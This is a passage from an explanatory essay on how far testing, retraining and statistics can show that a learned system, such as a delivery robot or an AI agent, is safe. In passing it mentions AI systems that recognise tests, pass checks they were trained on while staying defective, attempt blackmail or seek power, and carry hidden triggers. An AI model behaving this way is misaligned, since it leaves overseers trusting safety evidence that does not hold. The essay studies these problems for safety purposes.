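To make the search practical, Christiano suggested training a second system as the adversary. The two systems play a game in which one chooses the robot's actions and the other chooses everything that happens around it. If the game ends in a catastrophe, the adversary wins. The transcript goes into both systems' training data, with a score of −1 for the robot and +1 for the adversary, and the count of the adversary's consecutive losses returns to zero. Otherwise, the adversary scores −1 and the count goes up by one. The real delivery begins when the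 count reaches a chosen number.

A run of losses by the adversary is much weaker evidence than an exhaustive search. If the adversary still wins one game in a hundred, it has a 37% chance of losing 100 in a row. It may also never learn to cause some catastrophes, and more games against the same adversary would not reveal them. Christiano hoped the adversary could become so good that if it could not cause a catastrophe, the real environment could not either. But he thought the approach had serious problems and would not work by itself. Researchers have since tried repeated rounds of this kind on real systems.

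The main difficulty is that each new failure can take much longer to find than the last. Christiano illustrated this in 2018 by supposing that the nth failure takes 2ⁿ seconds to find. At that rate, developers would find the 16th failure within a day of searching and the 24th within a year. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousandfold increase in computing would find only about ten more, so a thousand years of searching would reach the 34th. The real world is far more varied than any training process, and Christiano considered it inevitable that kinds of failure the developers had missed would appear there.

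How bad this is depends on why the later failures take longer to find. If each is half as common in real use as the one before, a thousandfold longer search would leave failures that together happen about a thousandth as often. That would be excellent if the failures were misdelivered parcels, but not if they were catastrophes, because the search would never find every failure. Christiano therefore also proposed several ways to aid the search.

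### Why the corrections have to continue

Companies often stop training a system when they release it, and a mistake bound then no longer applies. The halving algorithm makes few mistakes because each one shortens its list of possible rules, but a system that is no longer being trained can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano imagines developers who train a system for a month and then release a fixed version. Without strong assumptions about the training data, they can guarantee nothing about its behaviour in use.

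The robot that misreads one snowy scene in a hundred would do so about 500 times in a million deliveries if the company stopped training it. If it kept learning by the halving algorithm and had already made 12 of its maximum of 20 mistakes, it could fail at most eight more times, in snow or anywhere else, provided the company found out about every failure and corrected the robot before the next delivery.

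Checking every decision takes a lot of work, but checking fewer lets more mistakes through. If people check a random 1% of decisions, the system will on average make the same mistake about 100 times before someone catches it. A system that would make at most ten mistakes if every decision were checked could then make about 1,000. Plaut and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a method makes at most R mistakes when it always learns the right answer, its expected number of mistakes is at most R × T/k when it learns the right answer on only a random k out of every T occasions.

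Random checks are especially inefficient when many answers depend on one small error. Christiano gives the example of a system that has to determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. Its trainers ask the same question about each half of the range and check that the answers are consistent. They then choose one half at random and check its answer the same way, repeating this until they reach a single number and determine by hand whether it is prime.

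Suppose the system's only error is to classify 1 as prime. Its answer about the whole range is then wrong but consistent with its other answers. The trainers discover the error only if their random choices lead them to the number 1, which happens once in 8,000 checks, so on average they would accept about 8,000 wrong answers before correcting it. Christiano concludes that trainers need a way to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

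### Asking for help before acting

If any of the robot's eight remaining mistakes might kill the child on the crossing, the robot needs to know that an action is dangerous without trying it. Plaut and colleagues describe a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. The learner cannot tell which is which, so no method can guarantee a good result without help from someone who knows.

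*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner with a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over. At each step the learner either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps. The learner never observes the probabilities. The goal is for its overall chance to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while it asks for help in an ever smaller fraction of steps.

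They assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. More precisely, suppose the learner is in situation x but does what the mentor would do in situation x′. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe then differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

This assumption alone is not enough. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there, so asking for help in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose L is 1 and the robot makes a million deliveries, in situations spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1 that is divided into 10,000 equal sections. A wrong action then causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average. If the robot asks for help only 100 times, it has to guess in at least 99% of the sections,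 and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of completing all the deliveries without a catastrophe is about 4 in a million, even though the mentor would certainly have caused none.

The robot does badly here because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm achieves both goals. It gives each candidate policy a weight and reduces the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. Before taking an action, it looks for an earlier situation, within a small distance ε of the current one, in which the mentor took that action. If there is none, it asks for help.

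The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. The mentor took the same action in a situation at most ε away, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes. The designers can make this total approach zero by choosing a smaller ε for a longer series of deliveries.

The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards in a world that is never reset and where some actions have permanent effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can, under similar assumptions. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking for help approaches zero.

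The guaranteed progress is extremely slow, though. If n measurements describe each situation, the bound on requests for help over T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). For twenty measurements and a million deliveries, that is about 720,000 requests, ignoring constant factors. The bound on the added risk of catastrophe falls so slowly that halving it would take more than four trillion times as many deliveries. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, although starting with existing data could improve the bounds considerably.

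The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. A picture of an empty crossing may differ by only a few pixels from one that shows a child's head behind a van. The safety assumption holds only if that measure puts the two pictures far apart. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the learner pessimistic instead of using a measure of distance. Their agent considers many possible worlds and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. It keeps the most probable worlds, enough to cover a chosen share of the probability such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy is worthless in the worst case.

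For any event that has never happened, such as the robot driving into a child, there is a possible world that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Evidence gathered before the event supports both worlds equally. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps taking the possible world into account. Causing the event would end all reward in that world, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. The agent is cautious because of the same underdetermination that prevents a tester from proving a system safe.

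The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. Let β be the share of the probability that the agent covers, and let w be the probability that it initially assigns to the twin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in 100,000, covering 95% of the probability gives a bound of 5,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A bound of 1% would require the agent to cover all but a ten-millionth of the probability.

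The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less, but Cohen and Hutter can't say how long this takes. Their proofs assume that the true world is among those the agent considers. Considering a broad enough range of worlds to make this plausible would take far more computation than anyone could carry out. The mentor must also be someone who would not cause the catastrophe.

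### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, declining to answer when its training does not settle the answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for this approach that holds for any inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary who knows everything about the learned rule.

Their algorithm first learns a rule from labelled examples. It then receives a batch of unlabelled inputs and looks for another rule that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs. It abstains wherever the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. If the algorithm were trained on Goodman's green emeralds and "grue" were among its possible rules, it would abstain from predicting the later emeralds' colour.

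Goldwasser and colleagues trained a variant of their method on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

The guarantee limits the sum of the error rate on new inputs and the abstention rate on inputs like those in training. With n training examples, this sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how complex the rules can be. Ordinary learning has an error rate of about d/n when the inputs in use resemble those in training. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the guarantee's limit is 3.2%, compared with 0.1% for ordinary learning. Matching the 0.1% on arbitrary inputs would take about ten million examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in general. An error rate of 0.1%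 would still mean 1,000 errors in a million decisions, and the guarantee does not rule out a catastrophic one.

If use is very different from training, the system may abstain most of the time. The rate of abstention can rise by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs in training and its probability in use. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for a newer algorithm. If the only difference is that snow makes up 0.1% of the robot's tests and 5% of its deliveries, the distance is 4.9%. The robot could then refuse up to 49,000 extra deliveries in a million to avoid about 500 failures. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where abstentions would fall unfairly on some groups of people, as they might if a system had learned mostly from light-skinned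 faces.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) allows the learner to reject a whole batch of new inputs if they differ too much from the training data. The learner must accept with high probability when the two come from the same distribution, and its error must be low whenever it accepts. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn any efficient method for rejecting batches into an efficient one for rejecting single inputs, if both have to work for every training distribution. Computer scientists already knew that rejecting single inputs was intractable, even for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Rejecting batches must therefore be intractable too, unless designers can assume something about the training data.

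Under suitable assumptions, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) provides the first efficient methods for broad classes of problems in which the system predicts a number. When the training inputs are bounded, these methods run as fast as the best known methods for ordinary learning.

A robot at a door can't wait for a batch of inputs before deciding what to do. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a learner that receives inputs one at a time, some from an adversary and the rest from a distribution the learner knows. Its algorithm resembles the halving algorithm but can abstain. It keeps a score for how much the remaining rules could still disagree, and calculates what that score would become if the correct answer were yes and if it were no. If both results are more than three-quarters of the current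 score, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave the higher score, so each mistake reduces the score by at least a quarter.

Over T rounds, this learner makes at most a constant times d log T mistakes. On average, it abstains at most twice on inputs that did not come from the adversary. As with the halving algorithm, someone has to tell it the right answer after each mistake.

Abstaining helps only if the system has something safe to do instead. A program that reads lung scans can pass an unfamiliar scan to a doctor. The robot has to act even when it is unsure, and its most common failure was stopping in the middle of a cycle lane.

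## How much a record without failures can show

Learners that abstain or ask for help need someone to keep supplying the right answers. The company with the delivery robot has only a record of 10,000 deliveries in which nobody saw a failure. Statisticians can turn such a record into an upper limit on the failure rate. The calculation is short, and most of the problems come from its assumptions.

### The rule of three

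Suppose the robot fails in a fraction p of deliveries and no delivery affects another. It completes one delivery without failing with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run without failures would be unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that gives the observed run less than a 5% chance. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n deliveries without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

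With 10,000 clean deliveries, the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 failures in a million deliveries. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company needs about 3 million clean deliveries. If a delivery takes twenty minutes, that is a million hours of driving, or about 14 months for a hundred robots working day and night.

The 95% is a property of the method, meaning that a robot whose true failure rate is above the limit would produce such a long run without failures at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this robot has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that also depends on how good such robots tend to be. Raising the confidence to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, so it takes only about 50% more tests to establish the same limit, but lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many.

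The rule can also reject good robots. One that fails half as often as the limit of one in a million has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. A test that allowed a few failures would be fairer, but it would have to be longer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for its length. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting that good robot and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose failure rate is right at the limit, it needs about 32 million deliveries.

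The classic use of the rule concerns driverless cars. American roads see about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), from the research organisation RAND, presents this figure as the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to prove, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

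Even that would only rule out a death rate worse than the human one. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. In their RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock put the required distance at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

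### Which tests count

The formula treats the 10,000 deliveries as separate draws from the robot's future work. Suppose the robot made them over 100 days, and one of its defects depends on something that lasts all day, such as a low winter sun. On a given day, either every delivery meets the trigger or none does. For that defect the company has 100 tests, not 10,000, so the limit is 3% of days.

Each situation also has to appear in the tests as often as it does in real use. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about three to four, the program would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers could have obtained that figure by weighting their results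 to match the real proportions.

For the robot, weighting makes the clean record much less reassuring. Its ten clean tests in snow are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in snow, and 5% of real deliveries will be in snow. The record is therefore compatible with an overall failure rate of 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million deliveries instead of 300. A thousand snowy tests without a failure would reduce snow's possible contribution to about 150 failures per million deliveries.

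Wiesbrock proposes listing everything that can occur in the system's operating conditions and assigning a probability to each combination. For a driverless train, the list would include the kinds of track, the signals, the weather and the people nearby. Testers then draw cases according to these probabilities, or use the probabilities to weight tests they have already run. They should keep dividing the situations into smaller classes until the failure rate is probably uniform within each one. Wiesbrock admits hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically.

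Uneven classes do no harm if the tests sample each class fairly, but engineers usually have to stage scenes of rare conditions themselves. An engineer who stages a thousand snowy streets may never include the one scene in a hundred that the robot misreads, and nobody knows what distinguishes that scene until the robot fails in it.

An average failure rate can also hide differences between groups. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people are equally common, the train meets this requirement on average even if it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million.

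### What a correction does to the count

The rule of three applies to one unchanging system. When the engineers retrain the robot, they have a new system, and the old robot's deliveries are evidence about the new one only if the retraining did no harm, meaning that the new robot passes every test the old one passed. The engineers cannot establish this from the old tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that a programmer who repairs one fault in an ordinary program may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how bad the new one might be. They think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

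A strict company would therefore reset its count to zero after every correction. Suppose it requires 3 million clean tests in a row, and its corrections don't change the overall failure rate. A robot that fails once in ten million deliveries would need about 3.5 million tests on average to qualify. One that fails once in a million would also qualify eventually, through luck, after about 19 million tests on average.

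For a claim about one delivery in a million, the count needs resetting even if previous corrections have all worked, although this seems wasteful. Littlewood and Strigini consider a similar argument about development methods. If someone initially knows nothing about a method's success rate, and it has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, ten successful corrections in a row leave one chance in twelve that the next will go wrong. That is reassuring about misdelivered parcels, but it leaves far too much doubt for a one-in-a-million claim.

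### Many defects, each very rare

Since the 1970s, software engineers have used reliability growth models, which estimate a program's current failure rate from the lengthening gaps between its failures. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models accurate in many cases, if the tests resemble real use and the reliability target is modest. The models are much less useful for demanding targets, because improvements in reliability slow down.

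In their data from a military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. After the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the model predicted an average of 289 units until the next failure. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the model predicted an average of 1,054.

The likely reason is that faults differ greatly in how often they cause trouble, so once the engineers have removed the frequent ones, each further repair makes less difference. Littlewood and Strigini cite Edward Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems, which found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter a particular one of these faults. But a program with a thousand of them would have an error about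 every five years, and repairing one would barely reduce that rate.

Adams's data also suggest that repairs can eventually stop helping. In some large systems, reliability levelled off because each further repair was as likely to reduce it as to improve it.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gave the example of an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time between failures must be about ten billion hours. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that similarly strict requirements had prompted their 1993 paper on ultra-high dependability.

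Butler and Finelli then asked whether a growth model could shorten the wait. They used data from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs one at a time from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first removal and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that each further removal would cut the failure rate to about a quarter. At that rate, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. This calculation generously assumes that a curve fitted to six points still holds at failure rates hundreds of billions of times lower.

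They found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely but engineers can test each input quickly, they can cover centuries of use in a short time. A system that receives one input a month, testable in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A robot company might hope to do something similar with simulation. If a hundred computers each simulated one delivery per second, they would complete 3 million in a little more than eight hours. The resulting limit would apply to simulated streets, though, and the company would need separate evidence that the robot fails as often on those streets as on real ones.

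All these programs were written by hand, and each repair removed roughly one fault. Retraining a learned system can do more good or more damage than such a repair, because it also changes behaviour in situations that nobody tested. Adams's thousands of rare faults are a good reason to expect many rare faults in a complicated system, but weak evidence about how many a round of retraining removes.

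### The chance of another clean run

Customers may care more about whether the robot will get through its million deliveries than about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini answer this question with Bayesian statistics. They start with a probability for each possible failure rate and revise it as evidence arrives.

Let λ be the failure rate per unit of time. The system survives a period t without failing with probability e^(−λt). Suppose that before testing, the tester regards every value of λ as equally plausible. This is called a flat prior. After a clean period t, the plausibility of each λ is proportional to the chance it gave to that clean period, and scaling these plausibilities so that they add up to 1 gives t·e^(−λt). To find the chance of surviving a further period s, the tester averages e^(−λs) over these values:

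∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s).

If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked without failure for a period t has an even chance of working without failure for another t.

The robot has an even chance of making another 10,000 deliveries without a failure, but only about a 1% chance of making a million. It would first need a million clean tests to have an even chance of making a million deliveries without a failure, and 19 million to have a 95% chance. That is more than six times what the rule of three requires for a limit of one failure in a million deliveries, because a robot exactly at that limit would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million deliveries.

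Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is rather unrealistic. It treats a rate between one and two failures an hour as being as plausible as a rate between zero and one, although nobody would build a machine that failed that often. An engineer with good reasons to expect a reliable system can start with a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how favourable it must be for the engineer to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing without failure, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must put that chance at 46% before testing, and the thousand hours raise it to 50%.

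The result is even more sensitive to the prior if the robot might have no defect. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance of that. If they regard every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely for a defective robot, the 10,000 clean deliveries reduce the chance of a defect to about one in 10,000. If they instead think a defective robot would fail once in 50,000 deliveries, the same record reduces it only to 45%. The first figure is so low because the engineers assumed that a defective robot would probably fail often. After several rounds of correction, the second assumption is usually closer to the truth, since the corrections will have removed the defects that show up often.

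Some systems are very reliable, and people have learned this by using them. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini do not deny that engineers can build such systems, but they argue that nobody could know the engineers had succeeded until the system had been in use for a very long time. Britain's nuclear industry responded cautiously by never assuming in its guidelines that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms.

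### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

So far the calculations have left out the 12 failures in the robot's first 2,000 deliveries. We can use those failures to learn about defects that had not yet appeared, with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Nine kinds of failure occurred only once in the 2,000 deliveries, each in a different delivery. So if each delivery is compared with the other 1,999, nine of them, or 0.45%, show a kind of failure that none of the others show. The Good–Turing estimate uses this proportion as the chance that the next delivery will show a new kind of failure.

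If failure kind i occurs with probability pᵢ on each test, it is still unseen after n − 1 tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected rate of failures of unseen kinds is then the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in n tests is n times the same sum. Dividing the observed number of such kinds by n therefore estimates the unseen rate, without assuming how many kinds exist or how common they are.

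The robot failed 12 times in 2,000 deliveries, a rate of 0.6%. If unseen kinds of failure account for 0.45%, the ten known kinds account for 0.15%. In the next 10,000 deliveries, an uncorrected robot should fail about 60 times, with 15 failures of known kinds and 45 of new ones. If the corrections had removed only the ten known kinds, the engineers should still have seen about 45 failures.

They saw no failures. The count of nine is small enough that chance could have made it five or fifteen, so the true expectation could be anywhere from about 20 to 85. Even if it were only 20, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 500 million, so something other than luck must have changed.

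Training the robot on ten kinds of failure may also have removed many kinds that nobody had seen. Or the later tests may have been narrower than the first ones, because the engineers returned to the same yard, chose better weather, or built the retest around the ten failures they already knew about. A robot that could recognise a test, or an observer who had grown less attentive, would produce the same result.

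The clean record fits each of these explanations. To tell them apart, the engineers should run a saved copy of the uncorrected robot through 2,000 deliveries chosen at random from the later tests. If those tests are as varied as the first ones, the copy should fail about 12 times, including about nine times in ways not on the list of ten. If it passes them all, the later tests were too easy, and the corrected robot's record is little evidence of safety. If it fails only in the ten known ways, the later tests probably concentrated on those.

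They should also run the corrected robot through 2,000 new deliveries, chosen the same way as the first 2,000. If the corrections removed only the known kinds of failure, it should fail about nine times, and its chance of passing them all would be roughly one in 8,000. They could also train another copy on five of the ten kinds and see whether the other five disappear. In Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiments, training on close copies of a test did not improve behaviour on a broader audit, which is a reason to do this before trusting the retest.

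The estimate depends on how the engineers sort failures. If they had put the nine single failures into three broad categories, such as collisions, wrong turns and unnecessary stops, every category might have had more than one member, and the estimate would have been zero. Finer sorting raises the estimate. A sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if correcting one should also correct the other, but the engineers have to guess whether it will before they have tried.

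Good–Turing also needs random tests, so the engineers cannot apply it to failures that an adversary has found. It counts a misread house number and a collision with a child equally. After the 10,000 clean deliveries, it gives an estimate of zero because no kind of failure occurred even once, so the company has to go back to the rule of three.

### Certificates for AI agents

Researchers have recently adapted these calculations to systems that try something many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of dangerous abilities, in which the developer hopes an AI agent cannot complete a task. The task is a series of milestones that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at each milestone and let it try several times. A clean sheet is a record in which the agent passes none of the milestones.

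One paper reanalyses a published record in which two of Google's early Gemini models each tried four milestones ten times and passed none. It then estimates how many attempts an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone, and the confidence level is 97.5%.

In the worst case that fits forty unsuccessful tries, the agent passes each milestone 8.8% of the time, so it passes four in a row with a probability of about 6 in 100,000. If every unsuccessful attempt sends it back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of four. Such a run could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of one occurring is at most about 166 times 6 in 100,000, or 1%. The record therefore keeps the risk within 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a longer computer calculation extends this to 185.

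If the agent keeps its progress, any four successful attempts will do, however many failures come between them. The number of ways to choose four attempts rises very quickly as attempts are added, so the same record covers only 10 attempts. At small success rates, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the agent's chance by about sixteen, compared with two if it doesn't keep its progress. An agent that saves its files as it works is closer to the case where progress is kept, so a tester who ignores this could overstate what the record covers by a factor of 17.

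Both numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use is no higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in that use. They stress that the test does not check this. An agent that reaches the third milestone on its own may understand its situation better than one that testers place there. It may also learn from its earlier attempts, or find a route that skips a milestone.

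Successes at different milestones may also share a hidden cause. Suppose 1% of agents receive a password that lets them pass every milestone, and the rest pass none. In tests with fresh agents, each milestone would have a 1% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives a 0.01% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1%. The multiplication is valid only if the 1% limit still applies to an agent that has just passed a milestone.

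This assumption is more demanding than the one about snow. A company can match the weather by looking up how often it snows, but to justify the transport assumption it needs to know how the agent's abilities depend on everything it has done before. This is a practical concern, because Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

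### Limits from a fitted curve

A statistician can sometimes learn more from each test by recording how close the system came to failing. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases a proposal for regulators on this idea. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions that the certificate will cover. The developer then tests the system against that standard without having to examine its internals.

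A car's emergency braking system, for example, must recognise pedestrians. To test it, the tester takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and makes many versions with small random disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens. For each version, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results, and adds a margin for the chance that the pictures were unrepresentative.

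The estimates rely mainly on a bell curve, which does not always fit. Levy and Perl report that it often fails for language models when the disturbances are random typing errors. In that case they would withhold the formal guarantee, or redraw the range of conditions until the curve fits. In one such check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answers. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact count was possible, the error was below 1%.

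Those are good results for failure rates of a few per cent. They are very little evidence about the braking example's rate of one in a billion per hour, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that rate. Curves that agree closely in the middle can differ enormously in their tails, and nobody has checked the tail at one in a billion.

Another problem is the added margin, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average. To reduce the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence, the tester would need about 2.3 billion billion samples. The zero-failure rule requires 4.6 billion for the same confidence, because it uses the fact that no failures occurred. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is very conservative, and they present the braking system as an illustration, not as a completed certification.

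Under the certification method, a material update invalidates the certificate, and the developer must test the system again against the same standard. If real conditions move outside the certified range, the stated failure rate no longer applies. Random sampling may also miss a narrow range of disturbances with catastrophic effects, in which case the method would certify an unsafe system.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

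Developers can also measure near misses in language models by calculating how likely a model was to give an answer that it did not give. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that a model responds to each question in a sample with a particular harmful behaviour. For most questions this probability is so small that an ordinary test would record a pass. But a few questions carry a much higher risk, and the highest risk in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows.

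"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" describes a method that fits a line to the riskiest questions in a small sample and extends it to estimate the highest risk in a much larger one. In tests against larger samples, the method could predict the emergence of harmful behaviours, such as helping with dangerous chemistry or taking actions to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many questions as the original sample contained. At that limit, a developer with 10,000 test questions could forecast risk across ten million, far more than a simple count of passes could support.

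The robot company could try the same thing with distances. Suppose the robot comes within 60 centimetres of a pedestrian in one delivery out of 100, within 40 in one out of 1,000, and within 20 in one out of 10,000. If the pattern continues, it will touch someone in one delivery out of 100,000, or about ten times in a million deliveries. The company could estimate this from a record without any collisions, and could make the robot keep a greater distance before anyone was hurt.

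The forecast works only if collisions are extreme versions of the near misses. Collisions with pedestrians whom the robot sees but passes too closely fit this pattern. A collision with a child whom the robot does not see at all may not, because the robot would drive on at its normal speed, and its distances from other people would not have shown the trend. The hidden triggers in Srivastava's proofs likewise cause failures without a trend in the record to forecast them. The company also cannot expect the old trend to continue after a correction that stops the robot from coming close to people it recognises. The correction would remove the near misses that supply the forecast's data, but it might leave the robot's chance of overlooking the child unchanged.

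## Searching for a system without the defect

Training the robot on a test to correct it weakens that test as evidence, because a later pass may mean only that the robot has learned the test. To avoid this, the engineers could discard any robot that fails, train another from scratch, and keep the first one that passes.

In March 2025, alignment researchers debated a numerical thought experiment about this strategy. Suppose 10% of the systems a company trains are sound, meaning free of the defect the company is testing for. The test correctly classifies 90% of sound systems and 90% of defective ones. Of 100 candidates, 10 are sound, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are defective, and 9 of those also pass. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being sound. Since 18 in 100 candidates pass, the company has to train about 5.6 systems on average to get one that passes.

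### Selecting with a test and training on it

The company could instead use the test during training and penalise the system whenever it fails. The thought experiment assumes that for every defective system that fails the test, there is another with almost the same internal numbers that is also defective but passes. Training changes these numbers in small steps, so it may turn a defective system that fails into a defective one that passes. Every system would then pass, but still only about 10% would be sound.

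That 10% is a guess about how training works, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. But this calculation doesn't apply to a system trained on the test, because the 10% rate of false passes is for systems that weren't trained on it. A robot that has never been in the test yard can't have learned to rely on the painted lines there, so if it stops at the yard's glass door, it probably recognises glass. After training at that door, it might stop because it recognises glass or because it has learned to rely on the lines.

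The usual loop of testing, correcting and retesting a model in effect trains it on the test. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns against relying on this loop and proposes predicting failures from the training data before training begins. When the researchers used their predictions to edit real training data, the resulting models often did better on a multiple-choice test of alignment, but it was unclear whether they behaved better.

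### Second tests and worse odds

We can restate the calculation in odds. A sound system passes the test 90% of the time and a defective one 10% of the time, so a sound system is nine times as likely to pass. We call this ratio the test's evidence factor. The odds that a candidate is sound start at 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies them by nine, which makes them even.

A second test with the same factor raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the system is sound. The company would have to train about 11 candidates to find one that passes both. This assumes that the tests are independent, so that a defective system that passed the first is no more likely than other defective systems to pass the second. If every defective system that passed the first test also passes the second, the chance stays at 50%. Two road tests both done in dry daylight come close to this. In an intermediate case,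 where the second test catches half of the defective systems that the first one missed and still passes 90% of the sound ones, the chance rises to 64%.

Critics of the thought experiment objected that its numbers were too generous. If only 1% of candidates are sound, and a sound system is only twice as likely as a defective one to pass, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being sound. It would have to pass seven independent tests of that strength before it was more likely than not to be sound.

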